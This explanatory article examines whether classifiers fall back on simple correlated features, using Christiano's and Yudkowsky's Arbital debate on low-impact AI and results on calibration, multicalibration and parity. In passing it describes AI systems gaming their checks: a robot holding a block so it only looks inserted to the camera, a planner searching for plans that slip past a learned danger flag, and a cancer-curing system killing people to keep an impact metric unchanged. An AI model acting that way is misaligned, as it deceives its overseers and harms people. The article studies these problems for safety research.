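# Do learned classifiers fall back on simple correlated features when the target concept is hard?

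## What is the argument that a learner can fall back on a simpler concept?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "waterbird" and "landbird". Engineers usually build one by collecting examples, labelling each with the right answer, and running a procedure called training, which adjusts the program step by step until its answers fit the labels. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which is high when the answers are far from the labels. Many classifiers give probabilities, and for these the usual loss is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%.

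The target concept is the property that the labels should record. A feature is any property of the input that a classifier can use to make its prediction, and many features correlate with the target concept without being part of it. The usual example is Waterbirds, a set of images that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues built in 2019 by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of land or water. The label records the type of bird. In the training images, the background nearly always matches the label: 1,057 waterbirds appear over water and only 56 over land, while 3,498 landbirds appear over land and 184 over water. In the test images, each type of bird appears over land and over water equally often. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images but only half of the test images.

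The bird's shape is a core feature, which means that it defines the target concept and still predicts the label when the data change. The background is a shortcut, which many researchers call a "spurious feature", because it predicts the label in training but not elsewhere. Using either term requires knowing how the data will change. "Simple correlate" is a more neutral term for any feature that is easier to learn than the target concept and statistically associated with it, whether or not the association lasts.

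A base rate is how often something occurs in a group. Waterbirds appear in 23% of all the training images, 85% of those with a water background and 1.6% of those with a land background. A person who cannot tell a duck from a sparrow but can tell a lake from a forest can use the background, the simple correlate, to make a base-rate guess. They would give every water scene an 85% chance of containing a waterbird and every land scene a 1.6% chance. This guess has an average log loss of 0.17 on the training images, compared with 0.54 for giving every image a 23% chance.

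A learner falls back on the background when it relies on it because it has not learned to recognize the birds. This looks like a defect in Waterbirds, but Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, once gave an argument in which the same behavior is reassuring.

### The exchange about low impact

The argument arose in a dispute about side effects in the comments on *Low impact*, an article that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had created on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. Surviving copies of the comments carry neither names nor dates. Attributing the argument to Christiano, who was at UC Berkeley in 2016, is therefore an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because he signed comments with the same position and style of argument under a sister article, *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), which went up on 15 March of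 that year. The exchange about low impact probably dates from that spring or somewhat later.

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues including Christiano, listed avoiding side effects as one of five practical research problems. Researchers were still making new proposals for this when Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed them in *Low-impact agency*.

Arbital's *Low impact* defines a low-impact agent as a hypothetical AGI (an AI system of broadly human-level ability or beyond) that carries out limited tasks and avoids disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects of every kind. Suppose its owners ask it to paint all cars pink. They would not want it to use self-replicating machines that keep replicating after the last car is painted. One way to prevent this is to teach the system which things in the world matter and must stay as they are. Yudkowsky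 thought this approach treacherous, because what matters depends on human values in all their detail, which no short rule captures. A list of forbidden effects could also leave out harms that nobody had thought of, and a system that gained new powers could cause them. He hoped that "have fewer side effects" might have a simple core. A system that avoided big changes, or checked each one with its users, would also avoid the big changes that are harmful.

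Nobody had managed to write that core down. An obvious attempt fixes a policy π₀ that amounts to doing nothing, and penalises any other policy π in proportion to the expected distance between the two outcomes, E[d(o(π₀), o(π))]. Yudkowsky described how a system told to cure cancer under such a penalty might go wrong. It might kill enough people to keep the death rate unchanged. Since the weather is chaotic and any action will rearrange the atmosphere, it might treat a hurricane as adding nothing to the penalty. Or it might take control of the weather so that its later actions would disturb nothing.

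Christiano replied that the choice between a list of injunctions and a measure of impact was a false one. He pictured an agent that learns to predict whether a human, if asked, would call a given change problematic, and that avoids changes it expects the human to object to. Nobody has to list the injunctions, since the agent needs only enough information to predict human judgments. If it predicts badly, it will be unsure about many changes, and sensible caution about them might still produce the behavior its users wanted.

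Suppose the agent cannot learn the complex, value-laden concept "important change" but can learn the simpler concept "big change". It can still use the simpler concept to predict whether a change is important, through the rule "if a change is big, it might be important". Christiano argued that if 1% of big changes are important, a reasonable learner that can learn "big change" will predict at least as well as if it gave every big change a 1% chance of being important.

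If 1% of big changes are important, predicting 1% for every big change gives an average log loss of 0.056. Predicting 50% each time, as a learner with no information would, gives 0.69, and predicting 0% makes the loss infinite as soon as one big change is important. Small changes presumably matter far less often, so size also helps to rank changes by importance. If one small change in ten thousand is important, a learner that uses only size can rate a big change as a hundred times as likely to matter as a small one.

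If that is right, a system gains no extra protection from learning a separate measure of impact and then avoiding or flagging high-impact plans, because learning to predict objections already provides that protection.

Christiano made a similar argument under the sister article, which discussed how to have an AI produce a safe burrito after seeing only a few. Yudkowsky wanted the system to learn a deliberately narrow concept of a burrito, so that nothing poisonous slipped in. Christiano answered that any agent able to learn the concept "definitely a burrito" could use it to score well, so the existence of such an easy concept was itself a reason to expect good behavior. He limited this claim to cases where some process can actually be run to decide whether a thing is a burrito, and where the only worry is that the learner will mispredict the result. He said he felt hopeless about the other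 case, in which one hopes that the system will extend the concept to new data as its makers intended. His condition also matters for the low-impact argument, where the deciding process is a human answering a question. The learner there is predicting what people would say is problematic, which is close to what is important but not the same thing.

Christiano had more general reasons for preferring a learned measure to a handmade one. He argued that learning had a much better track record than working things out by hand, and that it fitted existing systems, whereas the handmade approach seemed to require large changes in how AI is built. He also took Yudkowsky's difficulty in defining low impact as evidence that no clean definition would be found. In a longer list elsewhere on Arbital, he added that treating a problem as a learning problem turns a vague philosophical question into a precise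 technical one, and that it makes sense to postpone problems that better learning algorithms might later solve.

Yudkowsky wanted people to understand the measure of low impact, though he did not insist that they code it by hand. He allowed that they might train a system to make minimal-impact plans without having a definition, although the prospect unnerved him. He gave two reasons for wanting this understanding. First, the builders of the kind of system he expected would not want to make it so intelligent that they could take all learning for granted, and they would want to use algorithms they knew, so explicit attention to low impact might improve the odds of getting it. Second, a system trained on labels to flag dangerous things has learned some generalization, but nobody knows which. Yudkowsky compared it to an image classifier that the right pattern of static can fool. The next time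 the system gained new options, one of them might fool it in the same way, and this would be more likely because its planner would, in effect, be searching for plans that get past the flag. If low impact had an understandable core, knowing it would let people judge in advance whether the flag would keep working.

He also doubted that the two of them could settle the matter by experiment in time. As Yudkowsky (2016) put it in a signed reply of 16 March, if simple learners misbehaved, Christiano could say that more predictive power would cure them. If toy models did well, Yudkowsky could object that their test problems were the same as their training problems. He had no quarrel with pursuing both approaches in parallel. (He had a separate worry as well, that human checkers would not have the time to look at everything a cautious learner flagged.)

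Christiano suggested two possible weaknesses in his own argument and asked Yudkowsky whether either captured their disagreement. The first was that people might be able to specify a measure of impact that works in radically different circumstances, while a learned measure would fail after a big change of context, mainly the change from a weak agent with dumb plans to a smarter one with cleverer plans. The second was that the learner might be capable of using "big change" cautiously but not do so, because another strategy scored higher in simple environments and then generalized worse. Yudkowsky's stated reasons are closer to the first, but the second is a more serious problem for the argument because it applies even when the learner does exactly what its training rewards.

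### The argument as numbered premises

Christiano wrote the argument as a few sentences of prose. It has four parts.

1. The simple correlate is learnable. The learner can tell big changes from small ones.
2. The base-rate guess is therefore within reach. A learner that can tell big from small needs only one more number for each group, the frequency of important changes in it.
3. A reasonable learner does no worse than what is within its reach. So it predicts "important change" at least as well as the base-rate guess does.
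4. Good predictions, properly used, give good behavior. So the system behaves at least as well as one that consulted a separate measure of impact.

Of the four, the step from the correlate to the base-rate guess is the least troublesome, since estimating a frequency from labeled examples is about as easy as learning gets. But it assumes that the correlate is informative as well as easy to learn. If big changes were important no more often than small ones, the learner could still make the base-rate guess, but it would be useless because it would give every change the same number. Christiano's example has an easy, informative correlate, though the premises don't imply that every hard concept has one.

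It is less certain than it seems that a learner can learn the concept of "big change". Yudkowsky's examples of hurricanes and doctored death rates are objections to written definitions, and people recognize many things they cannot define, so the examples do not show that a learner would fail. But the sense of "big" that people care about is subtler than the quantity of matter moved, as the examples show, so a learner may end up with a cruder notion of size than the one the argument relies on.

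The argument depends mostly on the claim that a reasonable learner does at least as well as it could with any concept it is able to learn. "Reasonable" has to describe something that actual training procedures do, because defining it as "does at least this well" would make the claim true by definition. Even if we accept the claim, it only gives a lower bound on how well the learner predicts on average. It does not imply that the learner uses "big change" at all.

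Suppose there are 1,000 big changes, ten of them important. Giving each a 1% chance of being important, which is the base rate, produces a total log loss of 56. Now suppose that 20 of the changes involve chemicals and that nine of those 20 are important. A learner that gives the chemical changes a 45% chance and the other 980 a 0.1% chance improves the loss to about 22. But one important change did not involve chemicals, and it now gets 0.1% instead of 1%. If the system consults its operators about anything above 0.5%, it will miss this change when it uses the better predictor. On data like the training data, one miss in return for 980 fewer questions may well be worthwhile. But if the system later meets other important changes that don't involve chemicals, it will miss those too, while a rule that flags every big change would catch them. This is a numerical example of Christiano's worry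 about strategy, and the first three premises are all true in it.

"Properly used" means that the system weighs the probability of harm against the stakes. If it just acted on the likelier answer, it would allow every big change, because a 1% chance of harm is below 50%. Suppose instead that H is the harm a bad change would do and c is the burden of asking the operators a question. The system should ask whenever the probability of harm times H exceeds c. At 1%, it should ask about every big change if the harm would be more than a hundred times as bad as the question. A learner that knows only the base rate then behaves just like a system with a handmade measure of impact that flags every big change, which is the equivalence Christiano wanted. This requires the 1% to be about right. A learner that estimates 0.01% when the true probability is 1% will fail to ask in many cases where it should.

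### Four senses of "hard"

Christiano supposed a learner that is unable to learn "important change" and did not say what stops it. At least four different things could.

The learner may have too few examples. This can happen even with quite simple concepts if positive cases are rare. If 1% of big changes are important, a thousand labeled big changes contain about ten important ones, and it is hard to learn from ten cases what important changes have in common. More labels would solve the problem.

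A concept can also require too much computation. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine whether White wins a given position under perfect play, but working out the answer can require searching an enormous tree of moves. Extra labels help little here because the learner cannot do the calculation that connects the position to its label. Some judgments of importance may be similar, if a change matters only through a long chain of consequences.

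A third kind of difficulty is length of description. A shop's discontinued products are easy to look up but may follow no rule, so the shortest full description of them is the list itself. Yudkowsky meant this kind of difficulty when he called the question of what matters high in algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that would reproduce the answers. He hoped that a page might be enough to describe "big" and feared that a library would not be enough to describe "important". Concepts with long descriptions also tend to need many examples, since each exception has to appear in the data.

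Finally, the concept may be hard to extract from the learner's input. Christiano described a case he had heard from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her group had trained a robot to put a block into a slot, judging success through its cameras, and the robot learned to hold the block where it looked as if it were in the slot but was actually far away. "The block is in the slot" is a short concept that takes almost no computation to check if the positions of the objects are known. But it was hard to recover from the camera images, and "the block looks as if it is in the slot" was the simple correlate. As Christiano remembered it, the group fixed the problem by adding the positions of the robot's joints to the input, which changed neither the concept nor the learning method.

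The same distinctions apply to the correlate. When Yudkowsky hoped that "big change" would be simpler than "important change", he was comparing the lengths of their descriptions. To learn "big change", a system must also have enough examples of it, be able to compute it, and receive input that captures it. For example, the total distance that a plan would move every atom on Earth can be defined in one line, but no camera records it and no computer could calculate it.

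## Does learning theory guarantee a result at least as good as the base-rate guess?

Christiano's third premise was that a reasonable learner does at least as well as it could with any concept it is able to learn. Learning theory has a standard theorem of nearly this form for learners that reduce a training loss. The theorem replaces "reasonable" with two error terms, and the premise holds to the extent that both are small.

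### The base-rate guess and its advantage

Let x be the full description of a change and y its label, which is 1 if the change is important and 0 if it is not. The simple correlate s(x) is 1 for a big change and 0 for a small one. The base-rate guess is then

b(x) = P(y = 1 | s(x)),

the frequency of important changes among changes of the same size.

Suppose a fraction p of some group of changes is important and a predictor gives every member the probability q. Its expected log loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = p. Statisticians call a loss proper if reporting the true probability minimizes its expected value. So the best single number for the big changes is the fraction of them that are important, and the same holds for the small changes. A predictor that gives every change the same probability can at best tie with b, and only if big and small changes are important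 equally often. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) proves more generally that, for any proper loss, no other function of s does better than b.

The size of the advantage has a name. The best constant guess has an expected log loss equal to the entropy H(y), which measures how uncertain the label is. The base-rate guess has an expected loss of H(y | s), the average uncertainty that remains once the size is known. The difference is the mutual information between size and importance:

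I(s; y) = H(y) − H(y | s).

*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) defines the value of extra information, for any loss, as the drop in the lowest achievable expected loss, and shows that this value is never negative. *On Experiments* (2025) derives the log-loss case and its consequence that processing a feature cannot increase its mutual information with the label. A learner that acquires only a blurred version of "big change" can make only a correspondingly weaker base-rate guess.

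Suppose that 10% of changes are big, and that 1% of big changes and 0.01% of small ones are important. A million changes then include 1,000 important big ones and 90 important small ones. The best constant guess is 0.109%, which has a log loss of about 0.00852 nats per change (nats are the unit when the logarithm is natural). The base-rate guess, which uses the size, has a loss of about 0.00652. Knowing the size therefore reduces the loss by 0.0020 nats per change, or 24%.

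If both predictors have to answer yes or no, the base-rate guess has no advantage over the constant guess. Both call every change "not important" and are right 99.891% of the time. A feature improves accuracy only when it changes which answer is more likely, and size never does so here. If "predicts at least as well" referred to accuracy, a program that always said "not important" would satisfy the premise. Even some proper losses differ little between the two guesses. Squared loss, (y − f(x))² for a prediction f(x), is only 0.8% lower for the base-rate guess than for the constant guess, because it puts much less weight than log loss on rare events that a predictor had nearly ruled out.

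### The bound for a learner that minimizes training loss

Let F be the set of predictors that a training procedure could produce. For a neural network, F contains one predictor for each setting of the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the network's simple computing units. For a predictor f, let L(f) be its expected loss on new cases and Lₙ(f) its average loss on the n training examples. Training searches F for a predictor with a low Lₙ and returns a predictor f̂.

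Two things can go wrong. The procedure may stop short of the lowest training loss in F, and the shortfall is the optimization error, ε_opt. The training examples may also be unrepresentative by chance. The statistical error (or estimation error), ε_stat, is the largest difference between L and Lₙ for any predictor in F. For every f in F,

L(f̂) ≤ Lₙ(f̂) + ε_stat ≤ Lₙ(f) + ε_opt + ε_stat ≤ L(f) + ε_opt + 2ε_stat.

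The first step replaces true loss with training loss and the last does the reverse, each adding ε_stat to the bound. The middle step holds because f̂ is within ε_opt of the lowest training loss. The survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the bound in this form. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) gives a version averaged over possible training sets, in which the statistical error enters only once because the training loss of any fixed predictor equals its true loss on average.

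Putting b in place of f turns this into Christiano's claim. His second premise, that the base-rate guess is within reach, becomes the condition that F contains b. His third becomes the inequality, with "at least as well" weakened to "at least as well, give or take the two errors". The allowance is not large in the example. Size saves only 0.0020 nats per change, so if ε_opt + 2ε_stat exceeds that, the bound no longer implies that the learner beats someone who ignores size altogether. (How many examples it takes before a rare feature pays for itself is a question about training, which comes later.)

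A learner can also fail by minimizing its training loss too thoroughly. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Their setting had at least as many features as training examples, and the labels were partly random. Some setting of the weights then fits every training label, including the random ones. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Here it can keep lowering the training loss forever by scaling up the weights that fit every label. The probabilities move toward 0 and 1, and the expected log loss on new cases grows without limit. In terms of the bound, the optimization error goes to zero while the statistical error goes to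 infinity. Such a learner might memorize the important changes it had seen and give new ones a probability near zero, which would be far worse than guessing 1%.

Stopping training early fixes this, as Wu and colleagues proved: with a well-chosen stopping time, the same procedure approaches the lowest possible loss as the amount of data grows. Their stopping time depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice, so the result shows what good tuning could achieve but not how to choose the stopping time.

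### Average loss and loss on the big changes

On Arbital, Christiano makes a comparison with a learner that rates each big change at 1%. This reads most naturally as a claim about the big changes, but the bound concerns the average over all changes. A predictor could meet the bound and still do worse than that learner on the big changes, for example by identifying the important small changes with certainty but rating every big change at only 0.2%.

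| Predictor | Loss per big change | Loss per small change | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.109% for every change | 0.0693 | 0.00177 | 0.00852 |
| Base-rate guess | 0.0560 | 0.00102 | 0.00652 |
| Lopsided predictor | 0.0641 | 0 | 0.00641 |

The lopsided predictor does better than the base-rate guess on average but worse on the big changes. Suppose a system asks its operators about any change with a predicted probability above 0.5%. Over a million changes, it would ask 90 questions with the lopsided predictor and miss all 1,000 important big changes. With the base-rate guess, it would ask 100,000 questions and miss only the 90 important small changes.

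Nothing in training pushes a learner toward this particular predictor, and the limit on average loss also limits how bad its predictions can be. Because losses are never negative and big changes make up a tenth of cases, an overall average of 0.00652 means an average loss of at most 0.0652 on big changes. A learner that gave all big changes the same rating could not rate them below about 0.18% without exceeding that. This protection depends on big changes being common, because an overall average loss of L allows a group's average loss to be as high as L divided by the group's share of cases. If a type of change occurs once in ten thousand cases, the guarantee allows almost any loss on it.

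Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, sought the stronger guarantee of a single predictor whose loss on every group in a chosen collection is close to the lowest that any predictor in a benchmark class achieves on that group. For losses that allow this, they found a method whose required sample size grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. The learner may have to choose a predictor outside the benchmark class, because the best benchmark predictor for one group may be poor for another (*Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, 2021).

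Much of this work counts yes-or-no errors. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that any such learner needs on the order of (d_G + d_H + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. Here d_G and d_H measure the richness of the groups and of the benchmark class, ε is the allowed excess error, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. *Panprediction* (2025) obtains a group-wise learner by rounding the probabilities of a more general predictor at one half. That rounding makes the base-rate guess useless again, so the argument requires a group-wise guarantee about probabilities.

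### Calibration within groups

A predictor is calibrated if P(y = 1 | f(x) = v) = v for every value v that it gives, so that 1% of the changes it rates at 1% are important. This is a weak requirement, since the constant guess of 0.109% also meets it. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, strengthened it to multicalibration, which requires the same thing inside every group g of a specified collection:

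P(y = 1 | f(x) = v and x is in g) = v.

In practice the equation holds only approximately. The collection consists of groups that a simple computation, such as a small decision tree, can pick out from the data. Christiano's learner can learn "big change" in much the same sense.

If the big changes are one of the groups, then among the big changes to which an exactly multicalibrated predictor gives the same probability, the fraction that are important equals that probability. The predictor is therefore making a base-rate guess within the group, with its own output as the feature. A base-rate guess never does worse than a constant, so the predictor's loss on the big changes is no higher than if it had given them all 1%.

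A multicalibrated predictor may still give many of the big changes a probability much lower than 1%. For example, the learner in the previous section that singled out chemical changes is calibrated on the big changes as a group, even though it gave most of them a probability of 0.1%. Multicalibration rules out the lopsided predictor, because its probabilities are wrong for the group as a whole, but it allows a predictor that divides the group correctly on the available data.

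Hébert-Johnson and colleagues were concerned with fairness. They described a lender that puts its effort into studying other customers and gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. That probability may be right for the community on average, but it hurts the members who would repay. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues saw this base-rate guess as discrimination, while Christiano found the same behavior reassuring.

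Their existence theorem supports him, though. If a circuit of size s can recognize each group, and each group makes up at least a fraction γ of all cases, then some circuit of size O(s/(α⁴γ)) is multicalibrated to within α, whatever the true probabilities are. The bound depends on how hard the groups are to recognize, not on how hard the target concept is, so a predictor can be calibrated on every simple group without being able to represent the target concept.

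The proof includes a method for finding such a predictor. The method starts with any predictor, looks for a group and a predicted value where the prediction differs from the actual frequency, shifts those predictions to match, and repeats. Each correction lowers the squared error, so the process must end, and the result is at least as accurate as the starting point. Searching for a miscalibrated group takes the most computation. The search is trivial with two groups defined by size, but for a rich collection of groups it is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule slightly better than chance whenever the collection contains a good one.

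Multicalibration also takes more data than calibration. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), the number of examples needed for an error of ε generally grows as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about a thousand times as much data for multicalibration, compared with a hundred times as much for ordinary calibration.

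### When ordinary training is enough

Most engineers minimize log loss without correcting their classifiers group by group, so it matters whether that alone gives correct probabilities on the big changes. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that a predictor is nearly calibrated on groups if its loss is close to the lowest achievable with all the available information. This is little help here, because a classifier that cannot learn "important change" may have a loss far above that minimum.

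Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, found a condition for calibration that does not require the learner to be close to the truth. Under a strictly proper loss, which only the true probability minimizes in expectation, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment that depends only on the prediction lowers its expected loss. For example, if 60% of the cases rated at 70% turn out positive, replacing every 70% with 60% lowers the loss. They also proved an approximate version for squared loss. If G is the most that a smooth adjustment could lower the expected loss, and e is a smoothed measure of calibration error, then e² ≤ G ≤ 2e. A similar result holds for log loss if the adjustments act on the logarithm of the odds.

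Minimizing a proper loss therefore produces calibration if F also contains the adjusted predictors, but may not otherwise. Błasiok and colleagues give an example of failure with logistic regression. They took negative cases spread evenly from −3 to 1 on a line and equally many positive cases spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of a positive is 0 below −1, 50% in the middle and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest log loss is badly calibrated, although the model could have been perfectly calibrated by always answering 50%. A deep network can make an adjustment with a few extra layers. They suggest that good training would find such an easy improvement, but they call this part of their reasoning informal and speculative.

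*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), by Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, extends the idea to groups. Suppose a predictor f is wrong about a group that a network of k units can identify. Let c(x) be 1 inside the group and 0 outside, and let β be the average of c(x)(y − f(x)). Adding βc(x) to the prediction lowers the squared loss by at least β², and the corrected predictor is a network with k + 2 more units. So if a network has close to the lowest loss for its size n, it can be badly wrong about the group only when networks of size n + k + 2 have noticeably lower loss. That cannot happen at many sizes, because the lowest loss falls as networks grow and stays between 0 and 1.

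The theorem covers all but at most (k + 2)/α network sizes n. At each size it covers, every network whose squared loss is within ε of the lowest for that size is multicalibrated to within √(α + ε), for all groups that k units can identify. The theorem holds even if the target is far too complex for any of these networks. A small penalty on each unit removes the exceptional sizes, and the results extend to log loss.

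The theorem is weaker than it looks for rare events. Its measure of error scales with the size of the group, so a network that gave every big change a probability of zero would be off by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. To force the average prediction for big changes to lie between 0.9% and 1.1%, the error must be at most 0.0001, so α + ε must be at most one hundred-millionth. If ten units can recognize a big change, the theorem then allows at least 1.2 billion exceptional network sizes, so it gives no guarantee for any particular network with fewer than 1.2 billion units.

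This is partly because the general proof is loose. The lopsided predictor could lower its average log loss by 0.0008 nats by raising its big-change predictions from 0.2% to 1%. If F contains the corrected version, no learner whose average loss is within 0.0008 nats of the best predictor in F can make that mistake. Smaller mistakes are harder to exclude. For example, predicting 0.5% for every big change, half the true figure, adds only 0.0002 nats to the average loss.

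Błasiok and colleagues also assume unlimited data and computing power, and they prove nothing about gradient descent in particular. Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, objected that nobody can minimize the loss over all networks of a given size. They instead correct an existing predictor with small decision trees, whose inputs are the original prediction and the groups each case belongs to. The result is multicalibrated to within √(ε_loss + ε_round), where ε_loss is how much a second run of the correction would lower the loss and ε_round is the error from rounding the predictions to a limited set of values. Anyone can check ε_loss by running the procedure twice. Jin, Ngo and colleagues also found that ordinary training often does not reach multicalibration by itself. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration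 Gradient Boosting* (2026) has a related result for boosting, which builds a predictor by adding one simple rule at a time. If a group is miscalibrated, adding another rule will lower the loss.

The extension to language models is more tentative. A language model gives probabilities to pieces of text, so a claim such as "people would object to this change" has no single probability in its output. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore add up the probabilities of all answers with the same meaning. They prove that the resulting confidence is calibrated if and only if no adjustment from a certain family lowers the model's loss. They assume, with only partial proofs, that trained models have already made every easily learned adjustment. They expect calibration when a model has been trained only to predict text and can predict, before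 it starts to answer, how likely it is to give each kind of answer. They do not expect it after further training that rewards good answers, or when the model reasons at length before answering. Their measurements matched these expectations.

### From probabilities to decisions

Christiano's fourth premise was that good predictions, properly used, give good behavior. As before, H is the harm of a bad change that nobody checks, and c is the loss from asking a question. If the system asks with probability t, its loss on a change is ct + Hy(1 − t).

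In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) studied predictors that serve many such losses at once. A predictor is an omnipredictor for a family of losses if, for every loss in the family, a user who treats its probabilities as true and takes the best action does nearly as well as the best rule in a benchmark class. They proved that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that meet a mild limit on steepness, and that such predictors can be learned efficiently given a weak agnostic learner for the benchmark class. The asking loss qualifies because it is a straight line in t, so their result proves a version of the fourth premise: if the class contains the rule "ask about every big change", a system with a multicalibrated predictor will do nearly as well as that rule for any fixed H and c.

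Whether "nearly" as good is good enough again depends on the numbers. If the loss from asking a question is a thousandth of the harm, then never asking gives an average loss of 0.00109H per change, and asking about every big change gives 0.00019H. An omnipredictor with an error above 0.0009H could satisfy the definition without ever asking. The benchmark class also has to contain "big" as a yes-or-no rule, because Gopalan and colleagues showed that a guarantee for a set of functions need not extend to thresholds on those functions. A predictor that is multicalibrated for size as a number might therefore still do worse than the rule "ask above this size".

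A predictor can do as well as every rule in a class, for every loss in a family, and still give wrong probabilities. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues proved this in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) with an extreme case of a hard target, in which half of all cases are positive, in a pattern that no benchmark rule correlates with. Always answering 50% is then about as good as any benchmark rule. A predictor that answers 100% on the positive cases and 50% on the others is never further from the truth than that, so it still does as well as the benchmark for every loss. Yet its average prediction is 75%, when only half the cases are positive. Answering 0% on the negative cases and 50% on the positive ones would instead give an average of 25%. A learner can therefore pass Christiano's test with probabilities that are systematically wrong.

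They also showed that a stronger requirement closes this gap. For each loss and each benchmark rule, the predictor's own probabilities must correctly forecast how much better or worse it will do than that rule. Under mild conditions, this implies a form of calibration and correct averages as judged by the benchmark rules. The requirement is also sufficient for omniprediction, and according to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025), it is weaker than full multicalibration, which takes many examples to achieve.

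### What is proved

The learner's average loss is at most slightly above that of the base-rate guess if new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, the loss is proper, F contains the base-rate guess, and there are enough data and good enough optimization to make both error terms small. The same guarantee for the big changes alone requires calibration within that group. This can come from a deliberate correction, or from F containing the corrected predictors and training finding one that is almost optimal.

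It is hard to know in advance whether there is enough data to train a large network. Błasiok and colleagues think that current bounds on the statistical error are correct but too loose to explain how well networks do in practice. They see more promise in training that uses each example only once, as is common for language models, because every example is then new to the learner. Engineers can also compare the learner with the base-rate guess without using the bound, by scoring both on labeled examples kept out of training.

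Such a test doesn't measure performance on cases of a different kind. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, an essay on how far these guarantees could help with AI safety, considers two ways around this. In online learning, the learner predicts one case at a time and then sees the right answer. For some sets of predictors, its total loss stays close to that of the best predictor in the set, even if an adversary chooses the cases. But the theory limits only how many mistakes the learner makes, not when it makes them, so it may make one on a decision that matters more than all the others. In active learning, the learner asks for labels on cases where the predictors not yet ruled out disagree. If each label rules out about half of them, the learner needs few labels. It loses this advantage when each predictor differs from a common rule on a single case, and that case is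 different for each predictor, because a label may then rule out only one of them.

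## Does a hard concept always have a simple correlate?

The bound on a learner's loss is only as useful as the base-rate guess it refers to, and that guess needs an informative correlate. Some hard concepts have no such correlate, and parity is the standard example.

### Parity

Some hallway lamps have two switches, one at each end of the hallway. Flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off, so the position of one switch alone gives no information about whether the lamp is on. Parity extends this to more switches. The input is a string of n bits, with all strings equally likely, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in k secretly chosen positions are 1. The table shows an example with k = 3.

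| First chosen bit | Second chosen bit | Label if the third is 0 | Label if the third is 1 | How often the label is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

Knowing two of the chosen bits leaves the probability of each label at 50%, the same as knowing none. For any k, a single missing bit can flip the label, so a rule that reads fewer than k of the chosen bits can do no better than predict 50%, with a log loss of 0.69. Reading the last bit reduces the loss to zero. Christiano's claim that the learner does at least as well as the base-rate guess still holds here, but that guess is no more accurate than chance.

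Rules that read every bit can do slightly better. If the three chosen positions are known, guessing 1 when most of the three bits are 0, and 0 otherwise, is right 75% of the time. A learner that doesn't know the positions can apply the same rule to the whole string, but with 31 bits it is right only 50.25% of the time, which reduces its log loss by about 0.00001 nats per case.

Parity has no useful correlate only because the inputs are uniform. If each bit is instead 1 only 10% of the time, the label is 1 in 82% of cases where the first chosen bit is 1 and in 18% of cases where it is 0, so a single bit becomes a strong correlate. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) lists several results in which non-uniform inputs allow networks to learn parities efficiently.

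Parity also depends on cancellation, since a second 1 undoes the effect of the first. This can't happen in a monotone concept, where switching a bit from 0 to 1 can turn the label from 0 to 1 but never the other way. On uniform inputs, every bit that affects a monotone concept is positively correlated with it, so there is always a simple feature to fall back on, though the correlation may be tiny. For example, if the label is 1 only when 20 bits are all 1, switching one of those bits from 0 to 1 raises the frequency of label 1 from zero to about two in a million.

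Importance is probably closer to a monotone concept than to parity. A change that affects more things has more chances to affect one that matters, which is a reason to expect size to predict importance. Changes can cancel out, as when a plan deletes a file and then restores it, but this seems to be uncommon.

### Why parity is hard to find

Parity is hard because the learner has to search for the right positions, and it is not hard in any of the senses that might apply to "important change". It can be described by listing k positions, computed in k steps, and identified from few examples. With 30 bits and three chosen positions, there are 4,060 possible choices, and each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 20 examples nearly always leave only the right one. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made parity a central example in *Perceptrons*, their 1969 book on the limits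 of early neural networks, which contributed to a decade of skepticism about such networks.

The usual explanation of the difficulty comes from Michael Kearns's statistical-query model of learning. The learner can query only averages over examples, such as how often the label equals the third bit, and receives each answer to within some tolerance τ. Gradient descent works in much the same way. The gradient is an average of the loss's derivative over the data, as Abbe and Sandon (2020) point out in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*.

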